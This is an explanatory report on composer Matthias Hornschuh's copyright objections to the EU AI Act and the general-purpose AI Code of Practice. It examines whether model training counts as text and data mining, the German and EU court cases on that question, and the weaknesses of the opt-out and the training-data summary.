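# Matthias Hornschuh's copyright critique of the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

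## Who Hornschuh is, the EU rules he disputes, and what he asked for during the AI Act negotiations

Matthias Hornschuh is a German composer and a spokesperson for authors and performers. Since 2023 he has argued that European Union law lets AI companies train their systems on protected works without getting the creators' consent, paying them, or giving them usable information. He directs this criticism at the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the 2024 AI Act, and the July 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that AI companies can use to show they comply with the Act.

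The disagreement is about three questions. Does training a model count as "text and data mining", a kind of automated analysis for which EU law allows copying without permission? Can anyone enforce a creator's objection to such copying? And who, if anyone, owes creators money?

### The composer and his organisations

Matthias Hornschuh writes music for films and radio plays, trained as a musician and musicologist, and teaches film music and the music business at several European universities, according to his speaker profile from the Cologne music festival c/o pop (*Matthias Hornschuh*). In his 2026 Brussels speech, *Culture Compass for Europe*, he mentioned a book he wrote in 2025 on AI, culture and the devaluation of knowledge work.

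Hornschuh's political role is as creators' spokesperson for the Initiative Urheberrecht (IU, "authors' rights initiative"), a German umbrella body of authors' and performers' organisations. The IU appointed him in summer 2021, according to its *About us* page. He also chairs mediamusic, a professional association for composers of media music, and holds several posts in the cultural bodies of North Rhine-Westphalia.

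IU has a small office, and its influence comes from the organisations that sign its papers. It says it represents about 140,000 people, but its members are associations and unions. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 44 member organisations, funding from membership fees and public grants, and lobbying costs of between 20,001 and 30,000 euros for 2025. The only lobbyist in the entry is the managing director, Katharina Uppenbrink.

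One of those bodies is GEMA, the collecting society that licenses music in Germany and passes the fees on to composers, lyricists and publishers. Hornschuh sits on its supervisory board, as GEMA's *Struktur und Organisation* (2026) shows. GEMA has sued OpenAI and the music generator Suno, and it briefed the European Parliament on both lawsuits, according to its *Always on tour. As an agent of creativity*. Hornschuh is therefore an interested party. If AI companies had to license the music they train on, the fees would pass through an organisation he helps to oversee, and some might reach him as a composer. His interest is a reason to treat his estimates of harm and fair payment with extra care, but not to reject his legal arguments, which can be checked against the statutes.

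### The rules in dispute

Analysing a large body of text, images or sound by computer normally requires copying it, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. The 2019 directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as automated analysis of digital material "in order to generate information" such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot object to it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies, provided that they have lawful access to the work and the rightholder has not reserved its use (the "opt-out"). For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The directive does not require anyone to pay for copies made under either article.

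Germany put Article 4 into its Copyright Act as Section 44b. The lawyer Niklas Maamar explained the effect to members of parliament at an Initiative Urheberrecht (IU) evening in April 2023, in a talk that *IU Mag #7 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) prints in full. Under Section 44b, the author must act to prevent a use that would ordinarily require permission. Maamar assumed that the section allows companies to train AI on protected works, a reading IU would soon dispute. He added that authors had no practical way to opt out, because no technical standard for doing so existed.

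The AI Act left these exceptions unchanged and added duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. Under Article 53(1)(c), providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. Under Article 53(1)(d), they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 has a chapter on the copyright policy.

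The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its GPAI duties applied from 2 August 2025, although the Act as adopted gave providers of models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

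The European Union's "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act six days before 2 August 2026 but did not postpone the copyright duties. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months and, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. Enforcement of the GPAI rules began on schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists copyright policies and training summaries among the duties that the AI Office would enforce from that date. The omnibus did affect something Hornschuh had asked for by giving providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 extra time to mark synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

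### What Hornschuh asked for in 2023

His first long text on the subject, *Künstliche Intelligenz vs. künstlerische Intelligenz* ("artificial intelligence versus artistic intelligence"), appeared on 3 April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. In it he said he was writing for himself, because IU's members had not yet agreed on a position. He argued that rightholders must be free to release their works for training or to withhold them. He wanted a duty to license and pay for training data, disclosure that outsiders can check, and a fair share of the proceeds for rightholders. He also defended the creator principle of German law, under which only a human being can be an author, so whatever a machine produces by itself is not a protected work.

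The essay is less gloomy than the later campaign. Hornschuh expected demand for creative work to change rather than disappear, with stock photos, agency copy and generic background music going first. Some of the essay's evidence is poor. He wrote, without a source, that GPT-4 was five thousand times as capable as its predecessor, and it is hard to think of a measure that would yield that figure.

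In *ai, authors rights & moral and personality rights*, a keynote he gave in English at the SoundTrack_Cologne festival on 20 June 2023, Hornschuh divided the subject into input, processing and output. Input is the training data, including creators' works. Processing is what happens inside the model, which the operators themselves describe as a black box. Output is what the model generates. The division is useful because each level raises a different legal problem: copying at input, secrecy in processing, and competition and deception at output.

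He then listed five demands. The first four were transparency about the origin, nature, scope and legitimacy of training data, a label on everything an AI system generates, payment for works and recordings used in training, and a ban on training with works or personal data without consent. The fifth was "no human right for AI", which he admitted might sound silly. He explained it more clearly in his introduction to the June issue of Initiative Urheberrecht's magazine, where he argued that when legislators invoke artistic freedom or free speech to justify a rule on AI, those freedoms must belong to people only. This demand had some practical relevance because the Parliament's draft of the AI Act exempted deepfakes from disclosure where free expression required it.

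The magazine text goes further than the speech on payment. Hornschuh presumed that companies had already trained on every work available in digital form, legally or not. He argued that a model cannot unlearn what it has learned, so each act of training has a permanent effect and the payment should be correspondingly high and long-lasting. Nobody outside the companies could check his presumption in 2023, which weakens his claim about scale but supports his first demand.

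Much of the keynote concerns voices. Hornschuh described a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice reading *Mein Kampf*, and called it monstrous to separate a voice from its person. He argued that copyright and data protection have almost the same structure, since both protect a person's tie to something immaterial and inseparable from them. The comparison explains why he treats consent as more than leverage in negotiations. But it does not fully support a consent rule, because EU data protection law lets companies process personal data without consent on several other grounds, including "legitimate interests".

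Hornschuh wrote in the magazine that voluntary self-regulation of the kind then under discussion in Brussels could at most bridge the time until binding law applied, and must not replace it. The later Code of Practice is not quite the kind of scheme he was rejecting, because a provider that declines to sign it still has to meet the duties in Article 53.

His most drastic proposal, which was not among the five demands, was that companies providing foundation models, the large models on which most applications build, should not be allowed to run search engines, social media or other central platforms for digital content. In the keynote, he based this proposal on a worry about truth. If anyone can produce fake documents cheaply, he asked, how will people agree on what is true, and what if the companies that run the generators also own the distribution channels, as Google does? In his magazine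 introduction, he did not call for this separation but raised an economic worry. He argued that AI output competes with the works used in training, and that companies will soon find it much cheaper to make content for their own platforms than to license other people's repertoires. Taken literally, the rule would have made Google choose between its models and its search engine. Hornschuh nevertheless presented the whole programme as moderate: "We are not calling for a ban on driving; we need a traffic code."

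### The campaign around the AI Act

IU had addressed the EU institutions two months before that speech. Its joint statement of 19 April 2023, *Urheber:innen und Künstler:innen fordern Maßnahmen zum Schutz vor generativer KI* (2023), was signed by 43 associations and unions. Hornschuh credits the text to the lawyer Thomas Höppner. The signatories wanted the EU to admit a foundation model to the market only if its provider could prove, among other things, that it was open about the training material and had a legal basis for using it. They also asked for liability for generated content, for some of the computing to take place in Europe, and for the same separation of generation and distribution that Hornschuh later proposed in Cologne. They wanted copyright reform to follow as a second step, with a clarification that Articles 3 and 4 had never allowed generative AI to replace its sources without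 payment.

In a second paper from that month, *KI aus Sicht der Musikautor:innen und ausübenden Künstler:innen* (2023) ("AI from the point of view of music authors and performers"), seven music associations backed a moratorium of at least six months on the further development of AI systems. Hornschuh signed it as chair of mediamusic and was the person responsible for it under German press law, so he plainly supported it. But it is a joint paper, and none of his three texts from 2023 discussed above calls for a moratorium. The line about a traffic code suggests the opposite position.

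On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating text, which included a transparency duty for generative AI that the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked. Two days later IU demonstrated at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin under the slogan "AI? Act now!". Uppenbrink wrote in the June magazine that IU's work had partly influenced European policy. The timing is consistent with this, but publishers, record companies and authors' groups from other countries were pressing for similar things, and IU's papers contain no evidence that would distinguish its influence from theirs.

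On 19 September IU followed up with two documents, both marked as drafts, which list Uppenbrink and Hornschuh as contacts but name no individual author. In the position paper, *Generative KI* (2023), IU doubted that training is text and data mining (TDM) at all. In June Hornschuh had called the TDM rule misguided and blamed it for making the mass harvesting of culture possible, whereas IU now suggested that the rule did not cover the harvesting. (A study that IU later commissioned from the jurist Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober developed this argument.) IU preferred an opt-in, under which nobody may train on a work without prior consent. But it conceded that others read the law differently, and if the exception did apply, it wanted a workable opt-out and compulsory payment. It insisted that the money reach authors and performers, not only the companies that hold their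 rights.

The companion document, Initiative Urheberrecht's *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023) ("suggested wording for the AI Act"), turned this into proposed amendments to the Parliament's text. Its contact for queries is Hanna Möllers, a lawyer at the journalists' union DJV.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023. It met few of these requests, but IU still campaigned for it. Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024) is an open letter of 26 January in which authors' associations, publishers, record companies and collecting societies asked the German government to approve the text without further cuts at creators' expense when member states' ambassadors met on 2 February. They called the compromise a step in the right direction and the "absolute minimum" of protection. Uppenbrink signed for all of them, including GEMA and mediamusic.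 The ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

The final Act compares with IU's wording of September 2023 as follows.

| Subject | IU's proposed wording | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Complete, up-to-date list that identifies each item, for example by its web address | "Sufficiently detailed summary" on an official template |
| Consent | Prior express authorisation for any training use | No consent rule; a policy for respecting opt-outs |
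| Opt-out | Valid in any form, including website terms; no disadvantage for those who use it | Providers must identify and respect opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology; nothing on disadvantage |
| Payment | Fair payment, which rightholders cannot waive | Nothing |
| Territory | Training on works published in the EU counts as use in the EU | No such article; a recital extends the copyright-policy duty to models trained elsewhere |
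| Labelling | Visible label on all AI-generated text, sound and images | Machine-readable marking; visible disclosure for deepfakes and some texts of public interest |

The final text improved on the Parliament's June 2023 version for creators in two ways. Article 53 added a duty to respect opt-outs. It also extended the required summary from copyrighted training data to training content in general, so a provider cannot shorten its summary by deciding which material is protected. IU got perhaps half of what it wanted on labelling.

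The losses are larger, since consent and payment are missing, as are the rules on separating generation from distribution. A composer cannot learn from a summary whether a model was trained on a particular song, which makes a claim for payment hard to bring. Article 53 also refers providers to the opt-out in Article 4 of the directive, which makes it harder to argue that training was never text and data mining. IU's own wording had provided for opt-outs under that article in case the courts ruled that training was text and data mining. The legislators adopted a version of this fallback but left out the payment IU had attached to it.

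## Whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining

If training is text and data mining (TDM), Article 4 lets AI companies do it without a licence or payment, provided they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholders haven't opted out. If it isn't TDM, no other exception in EU law obviously fits, and companies need a licence for every protected work they copy. Between June 2023 and September 2024, Hornschuh moved from the view that training is TDM to the view that it isn't.

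### How his position changed

In June 2023, Hornschuh called the TDM rule misguided and asked for its revision, treating it as applicable to AI training. IU's position paper that September raised doubts about whether it was, and seems to have influenced him. In October he presented a slide, *Urheberrecht & Generative Künstliche Intelligenz*, which cites IU's paper as its source and is headed "TDM or new kind of use?"

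The slide separates scraping, training and the finished model. Scraping produces copies that form a database, which companies generally keep after training. Training turns the content into parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Hornschuh called the result a "representation" or "manifestation" of the content and accepted that it is not a one-to-one copy. He marked as unclear whether the model is legally a copy, but noted that it contains content and can reproduce it. He wrote that the legal basis tends not to lie in text and data mining. German copyright law uses "kind of use" as a technical term and lets authors license each kind separately, so a contract that predates a new kind of use does not necessarily cover it.

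By 5 September 2024, Hornschuh no longer phrased the point as a question. In *Snake Oil Regulation*, a speech at the European Parliament, he said, "The training of generative AI models is not Text and Data Mining" (Hornschuh, 2024). He added that training involves many clear violations of copyright, which creators can challenge in national and European courts.

Hornschuh was speaking at the presentation of Dornis and Stober's study, which IU had commissioned. He told the audience this and said that whoever commissions a study can hope for solid results but cannot influence them. That may well be true of the results, but a client still chooses the authors and the question. Hornschuh had already raised the doubt on a slide eleven months earlier, but the study gave him a worked-out legal argument and, apparently, the confidence to state a contested reading of the law as a finding.

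Hornschuh did not rely solely on the argument that training falls outside the text and data mining exception. In the same speech he demanded that creators who opt out have a real chance of enforcing their decision, and an opt-out matters only if the exception applies. He also pointed out that companies began scraping long before the 2019 directive, so they cannot have been relying on it then. This point helps with copies made before Section 44b took effect in Germany in June 2021, but not with works that companies download today.

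### The study's argument

Dornis and Stober's *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024) ("Copyright and the training of generative AI models") looks for acts of copying at each stage of a model's development. At the earliest stage, a developer downloads works, cleans them up, converts them to a uniform format and stores them. Each of these steps can involve a reproduction in the legal sense, which few people dispute. EU law has a separate exception for temporary copies, such as those a browser makes while displaying a page, but it covers only transient or incidental copies, and Dornis and Stober do not think training sets qualify.

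Dornis and Stober's next claim, that training creates another reproduction inside the model, is more controversial. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, and has its parameters adjusted according to how wrong the prediction was. After a very large number of adjustments, the parameters reflect statistical relationships in the training material. They do not store works as separate files, but some models will produce long passages of particular works almost word for word, and Dornis and Stober conclude that such works are present in the parameters, in whole or in part.

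Dornis and Stober base their argument about text and data mining on a distinction between a work's content, which they call semantic information, and its expression, which they call syntactic information. Suppose a historian runs ten thousand novels through a program to find out when railways start to appear in fiction. She has to copy the novels, but she wants a fact about them, and copyright does not protect facts. Training a generative model requires the actual sequences of words, notes or pixels, because the model has to produce new sequences of the same sort. Dornis and Stober argue that training therefore exploits the expression that copyright protects, and that legislators never meant an exception for gathering information to cover this. They add that the model's output competes with the works used to train it, which the results of mining for facts do not normally do.

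The distinction explains what creators object to, but it is a poor test of whether the exception applies. Scholars who try to identify the author of an anonymous play count its function words and measure its sentences. They are analysing expression, and it would be odd to deny that this is text mining. They differ from an AI company in that they do not sell competing works. The objection therefore has to rest mainly on competition, which the definition of TDM does not mention.

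Copyright is territorial, and much of the training happens in the United States, where European reproduction rights do not apply. Dornis and Stober therefore argue that a model containing protected works makes those works available to the public wherever people can download it or use it through a service such as ChatGPT. If those people are in Germany, the infringement occurs there too, and a German court can hear the case. This argument, which holds only if the model does contain the works, is the basis for Hornschuh's remark about bringing violations to European courts.

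How many works a model contains is partly an empirical question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, accept that researchers have extracted verbatim or near-verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some models, and that the parameters must encode those works in some form. They expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses that he has represented AI companies in several of the relevant lawsuits. Still, their test gives considerable support to Dornis and Stober's position for famous texts, which appear many times in the training data, but much less for a composer's radio-play score that appeared online once. Hornschuh told the Parliament that companies had used everything ever available online, but even if they had, the models would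 not necessarily still contain all of it.

### The case for applying the exception

The opposing argument starts from the directive's definition, which covers "any automated analytical technique" and lists correlations as one possible result. Training is automated, analyses digital text, and produces a set of correlations among words. The definition does not exclude information about expression or depend on what the miner does with the results, so a court that adopted Dornis and Stober's distinction would have to add it to the text.

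Legislators have also acted as if the exception applies. When the German government introduced Section 44b in 2021, its explanatory memorandum mentioned the importance of TDM for machine learning. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs under Article 4 also suggests that the exception covers training, because the duty would have little purpose if training lay outside Article 4 and needed a licence anyway. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright academics, noted that the duty was added in the final stage of negotiation, amid growing concern about tools that generate text, images, music and films. The legislature therefore knew about generative AI when it adopted the duty.

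According to one of the Act's recitals, however, developers may use TDM techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse content, which does not mean that all of training is TDM. The duty would still make sense if Article 4 covered only the gathering and sorting of data. But to accept this reading, a court would have to believe that legislators regulated these preliminary steps and left training itself unlawful without mentioning it.

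Most German legal scholars who have written on the question, including Katharina de la Durantaye and Franz Hofmann, think the text and data mining exception covers training. Niklas Maamar assumed the same in his 2023 talk for IU. Hornschuh concedes that he is in the minority. Dornis and Stober attribute the majority view to lawyers debating training without examining the technology closely enough, which is why they, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, wrote their study together.

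Technical misunderstanding is a weak explanation for the whole disagreement, because the majority's main arguments concern the breadth of a definition and the meaning of a cross-reference, and a better understanding of neural networks changes neither. Some of the early commentary appeared within months of ChatGPT's release and may have passed quickly over memorisation. But the technical detail does not all favour creators, since it also shows how little of most individual works a model retains.

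Hornschuh's position has some support outside Germany. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the reach of the exceptions as still debated. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) disputes that they extend to generative uses, and the IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) takes a narrower position, as its title indicates. The German courts have come close to a middle position, in which Article 4 covers much of what a developer does but some of it still needs a licence.

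He remarked in Brussels that American fair use might not cover training either, but this suggestion has had less support so far. Verfassungsblog reported that by July 2025 two lower US courts had ruled that fair use could cover it.

### Kneschke v LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association that published a free dataset covering 5.85 billion images. The dataset contains each image's web address and caption, but not the images themselves. To build it, LAION had to download each image and use software to check whether it matched its caption. In 2021 it downloaded one of Kneschke's images from the site of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated access.

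The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the photographer's claim on 27 September 2024, three weeks after Hornschuh's speech. It held that LAION had copied the photograph to extract information about a correlation, namely whether the picture and text matched, and that the exception for scientific research protected this copying. The court also declined to read the TDM rules narrowly enough to exclude AI datasets, citing the AI Act's reference to Article 4.

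The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the judges confined their reasoning to the steps that precede training and left open whether the training of generative models is covered. (They also found the agency's terms insufficiently machine-readable, a point that belongs to the dispute over opt-outs.)

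Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, not any later training with it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining requires evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software compared one image with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. Koch said the court would have to refer any open question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

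Defenders of AI training often cite LAION, and the case does weaken Hornschuh's position on data collection. If the Federal Court agrees with the Hamburg court, it will be hard to argue in Germany that building a training set always requires a licence. The case is of very little help to either side on training itself, because LAION's software checked captions, which is much closer to the historian's search for railways than to teaching a model to make pictures.

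### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which Hornschuh helps to oversee, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT produced largely verbatim in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and reflect only what they have learned from the data as a whole, and that users are responsible for the output their prompts produce.

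On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA. It found that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities, since anyone could make them perceptible with a prompt. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

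The judges accepted that language models fall in principle within the scope of the TDM exception. They found that it covers the copying needed to assemble training material, because such copies serve only analysis and so do not harm the author's interest in exploiting the work. That reasoning does not hold where training fixes the work itself in the model, so the exception does not apply there.

This ruling is the best support Hornschuh has from a court. The German judges accepted that works can persist in a model, which was the most disputed step in Dornis and Stober's argument, and they held an American company's business liable. But they rejected his general proposition. They reasoned that training that extracts patterns without memorising works is TDM, and that a creator has to show that the model reproduces her particular work. That is easy to show for a hit song, but most of the creators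 IU represents probably couldn't show it for their own work.

Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticizes the ruling from the other direction, objecting that the court mistook training for copying. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de.

That article reports a further Munich judgment, of 31 July 2026, in which GEMA largely won against the music generator Suno. The judgment concerns six songs and is not final. It forbids Suno to copy certain works or train its model on them without consent, which is closer to what Hornschuh wants than the OpenAI ruling. But a ban on training does not necessarily mean that training is not TDM, because the exception also does not apply when a company lacks lawful access or ignores a valid opt-out.

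### Like Company v Google

In the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, a Hungarian court asked whether training a language model falls under the TDM exception, even though the claimant does not claim copyright. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, relying on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the case's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included a pool and a public controversy that the article had not mentioned. The European Copyright Society said the facts in the Hungarian court's reference were unclear and urged the judges to be cautious.

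Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, he considers the training questions inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any case. He answered the questions anyway for completeness. In his view, the TDM exception generally permits the use of protected works to train large language models.

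Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, agrees with Dornis and Stober that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. But he interprets the text and data mining exception by its wording, context and purpose and finds that it applies. Both the finding and the analysis behind it count against Hornschuh. Szpunar treats the stages before training, training itself and the trained model separately, much as Dornis and Stober do, so a failure to look at the technology cannot easily explain his conclusion.

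Szpunar also considers the three-step test, under which exceptions may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Hornschuh's complaint that AI companies use works to build a product that will "substitute us in our very own core markets" fits most naturally under this test. Szpunar concludes that the test does not call for a different interpretation.

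His view has limits that creators could use. The requirement of lawful access rules out training on obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains, and opt-outs still apply. He also thinks a chatbot that retrieves an article live can infringe the publisher's right if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He therefore considers substitution relevant when the system produces an answer, but not when a company trains the model.

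The opinion does not bind the judges, although they often follow such advice, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The Court had not given judgment by early December 2026. If it accepts his advice on admissibility, it need not rule on training, which would leave a detailed opinion against Hornschuh but no binding answer. A referral in the LAION case might not provide one either, since that dispute concerns only the dataset. OpenAI's appeal in Munich does concern a model, but it is about songs that the model had memorised.

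## Whether creators can refuse and check: the opt-out, the Code of Practice and the training-data summary

If the Court of Justice follows its Advocate General, creators who object to training will have to rely on the opt-out. Hornschuh's test, from his September 2024 speech, is whether creators can say no and have "a chance to enforce our decision".

Hornschuh doubted the opt-out from the start. In his introduction to Initiative Urheberrecht's June 2023 magazine, he asked for a workable reservation procedure or, better, a consent procedure, with an interoperable data format in which creators could declare their agreement. Under a consent procedure, a company would not have permission to use a work if its mark were missing or unreadable, so the creator would not lose protection.

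### Where the opt-out breaks

Initiative Urheberrecht (IU) set out its detailed case against the opt-out in *Leitplanken für generative KI* ("guard rails for generative AI"), a statement for the German parliament's culture committee in February 2026. Sabine Richly and Katharina Uppenbrink signed it, and Hornschuh did not. They argue that an opt-out works only if rightholders can mark every copy of their works, a common machine-readable standard exists, all AI companies comply, someone can prove whether they did, and violations lead to sanctions. In their view, none of these conditions is met.

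Jana Brandt, a hypothetical composer, has written a song. The recording is on a streaming service, the words are on a lyrics site, and a broadcaster has posted a live session on its page. She doesn't want any company to train AI on any of it.

The usual way to opt out is with robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a website crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may read. Only a site's operator can edit the file, and Brandt operates none of these sites. The streaming service keeps crawlers out anyway because its music is behind a login. The lyrics site depends on search traffic and blocks no crawlers. The broadcaster blocks several AI crawlers by name, but not one that a new company launched last month. Brandt can ask for changes, but she may not get them. As IU points out, individual authors and performers typically do not publish or distribute their works themselves.

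She could have her publisher write a reservation into the recording's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. That wouldn't cover the lyrics, because a fan typed them in. It helps with the live session only if the broadcaster keeps the metadata and the crawler reads that format. If a crawler ignores the reservation, Brandt will probably never know, since she cannot see the company's crawling logs or datasets. She can ask a chatbot for her lyrics, but that will probably prove nothing unless the song is as well known as those in GEMA's Munich case. Without proof, she is unlikely to get a court order or damages.

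The example supports IU's point about marking, but some of IU's evidence is thin. It backs its claim that AI companies ignore robots.txt with a single web article. An opt-in would also be vulnerable to failures of compliance, proof and sanctions. If Brandt cannot show that a company copied her song despite her reservation, she could not show under an opt-in that it copied the song without a licence. IU concedes that any rule, including an opt-in, stays weak in a dispute without audit rights. An opt-in would clearly fix the marking problem, because Brandt would no longer have to mark anything.

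IU also argues that a later opt-out cannot affect models that companies have already trained, or the models and applications built on them. This argument is most persuasive for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw it, at great cost, or leave the song out of the next one. Leading companies replace their models often, so a late opt-out is still useful, though it does not undo the earlier use.

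IU objects to the opt-out on principle. It argues that most rightholders would opt out if they could, so the exception would become the normal case and millions of people would have to object one by one to restore the protection they started with. IU offers no survey to support this. The claim is plausible for the professionals IU represents, but copyright also protects holiday blogs, product reviews and forum posts, whose writers have mostly never thought about licensing. An opt-in would put all of that off limits unless someone found the writers and asked them. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, similarly argues that very high transaction costs can justify a copyright exception. The dispute is partly about which rightholders the default should be designed for, since one that suits composers may work badly for the rest of the web.

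### The search for a standard

At IU's parliamentary evening in 2023, Niklas Maamar proposed fixing the opt-out by extending robots.txt. For each file, an entry would show whether training was forbidden, allowed, or allowed for a fee. Authors would choose a fee level from a standard tariff, and AI companies would decide whether to pay or use only free material. A clearing house would collect the money and distribute it through the collecting societies. Maamar chose robots.txt because large technology companies already knew and respected it, and he thought individual authors could use it. He admitted that his scheme would give authors no lasting share of AI revenue and would not cover training outside the EU.

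For Brandt, the scheme would set the format and the price, but site operators would still control the files. No one has made Maamar's version the standard. Robots.txt today only allows or disallows access. It has no field for a fee, and it can separate search from training only if a company uses different crawler names for the two.

The European Commission has been trying to agree on additional formats for reserving rights. It consulted on them over the winter of 2025–2026 and promised a list of generally agreed solutions, to be reviewed at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reports in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and exposed strong disagreement. In July 2026 the Commission told Parliament that the talks were still under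 way, in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

The same reply mentions a nearly finished study of a central registry of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. Such a registry would suit Brandt much better than robots.txt, because she would register the song once and a company could recognise the recording wherever its crawler found it. But companies would have to check what they download against the registry, and a fingerprint of the recording would not necessarily catch a cover version or the typed-out lyrics.

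### What signatories of the Code promise

Hornschuh does not appear to have published a view of his own on the finished Code of Practice. The objections below are IU's. Of the Code's 40 measures, five concern copyright, by the count of the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu commits signatories to the following:

- Measure 1.1: write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it current, and make someone responsible for it. Signatories are "encouraged" to publish a summary.
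- Measure 1.2: when crawling the web, do not get around paywalls or similar barriers, and skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
- Measure 1.3: use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and respect other machine-readable opt-outs once a standards body has adopted them or an EU-level process has agreed on them. Publish information about the crawlers.
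- Measure 1.4: take proportionate technical steps to stop models from reproducing training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service.
- Measure 1.5: name a contact for rightholders and handle their complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

Signing the Code does not make a company's copying lawful. The preamble states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright", and rightholders keep any claims they had.

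### IU's objections, checked against the texts

Richly's assessment for Initiative Urheberrecht (IU), *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* ("first assessment of the final Code of Practice"), is dated 21 July 2025. She first objects that companies need only describe their data in general terms, such as "web crawling" or "text", and never have to name datasets, domains or works. Rightholders therefore cannot find out whether a company used their material.

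This complaint is misdirected, because disclosure of training content is not part of the Code, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out. It belongs to the training-data summary, whose template appeared on 24 July, three days after Richly wrote. The wait also frustrated lawyers who advise companies. In Pinsent Masons' *GPAI models code provides guidance but also leaves questions unanswered*, Nils Rauer called the missing template a centrepiece of the copyright chapter.

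The template addressed part of the objection. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets and their own crawlers, and to list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. If a large company scraped 20 million domains, its list would have two million entries, quite possibly including Brandt's lyrics site and the broadcaster, but probably not her own small website. For unlisted domains, the Commission only recommends that companies answer rightholders' questions.

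IU was right about individual works. The Commission explains that a list of works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires, and that it also had to protect trade secrets. That is a fair reading of the Act, so IU's disagreement here is with the legislators. The template also lets companies describe private datasets from third parties in general terms unless the datasets are already publicly known, which leaves purchases from data brokers largely hidden from creators. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, found in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had adopted the categories from that proposal but weakened much of the detail.

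IU is mostly wrong to object that companies can escape all transparency duties by releasing a model under an open-source licence. Article 53(2) lifts only the duties to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory, and the Commission's notice confirms this for the summary. The exemption does take some leverage away from outsiders, because the documentation includes information on where data came from, but rightholders never had a right to see that documentation.

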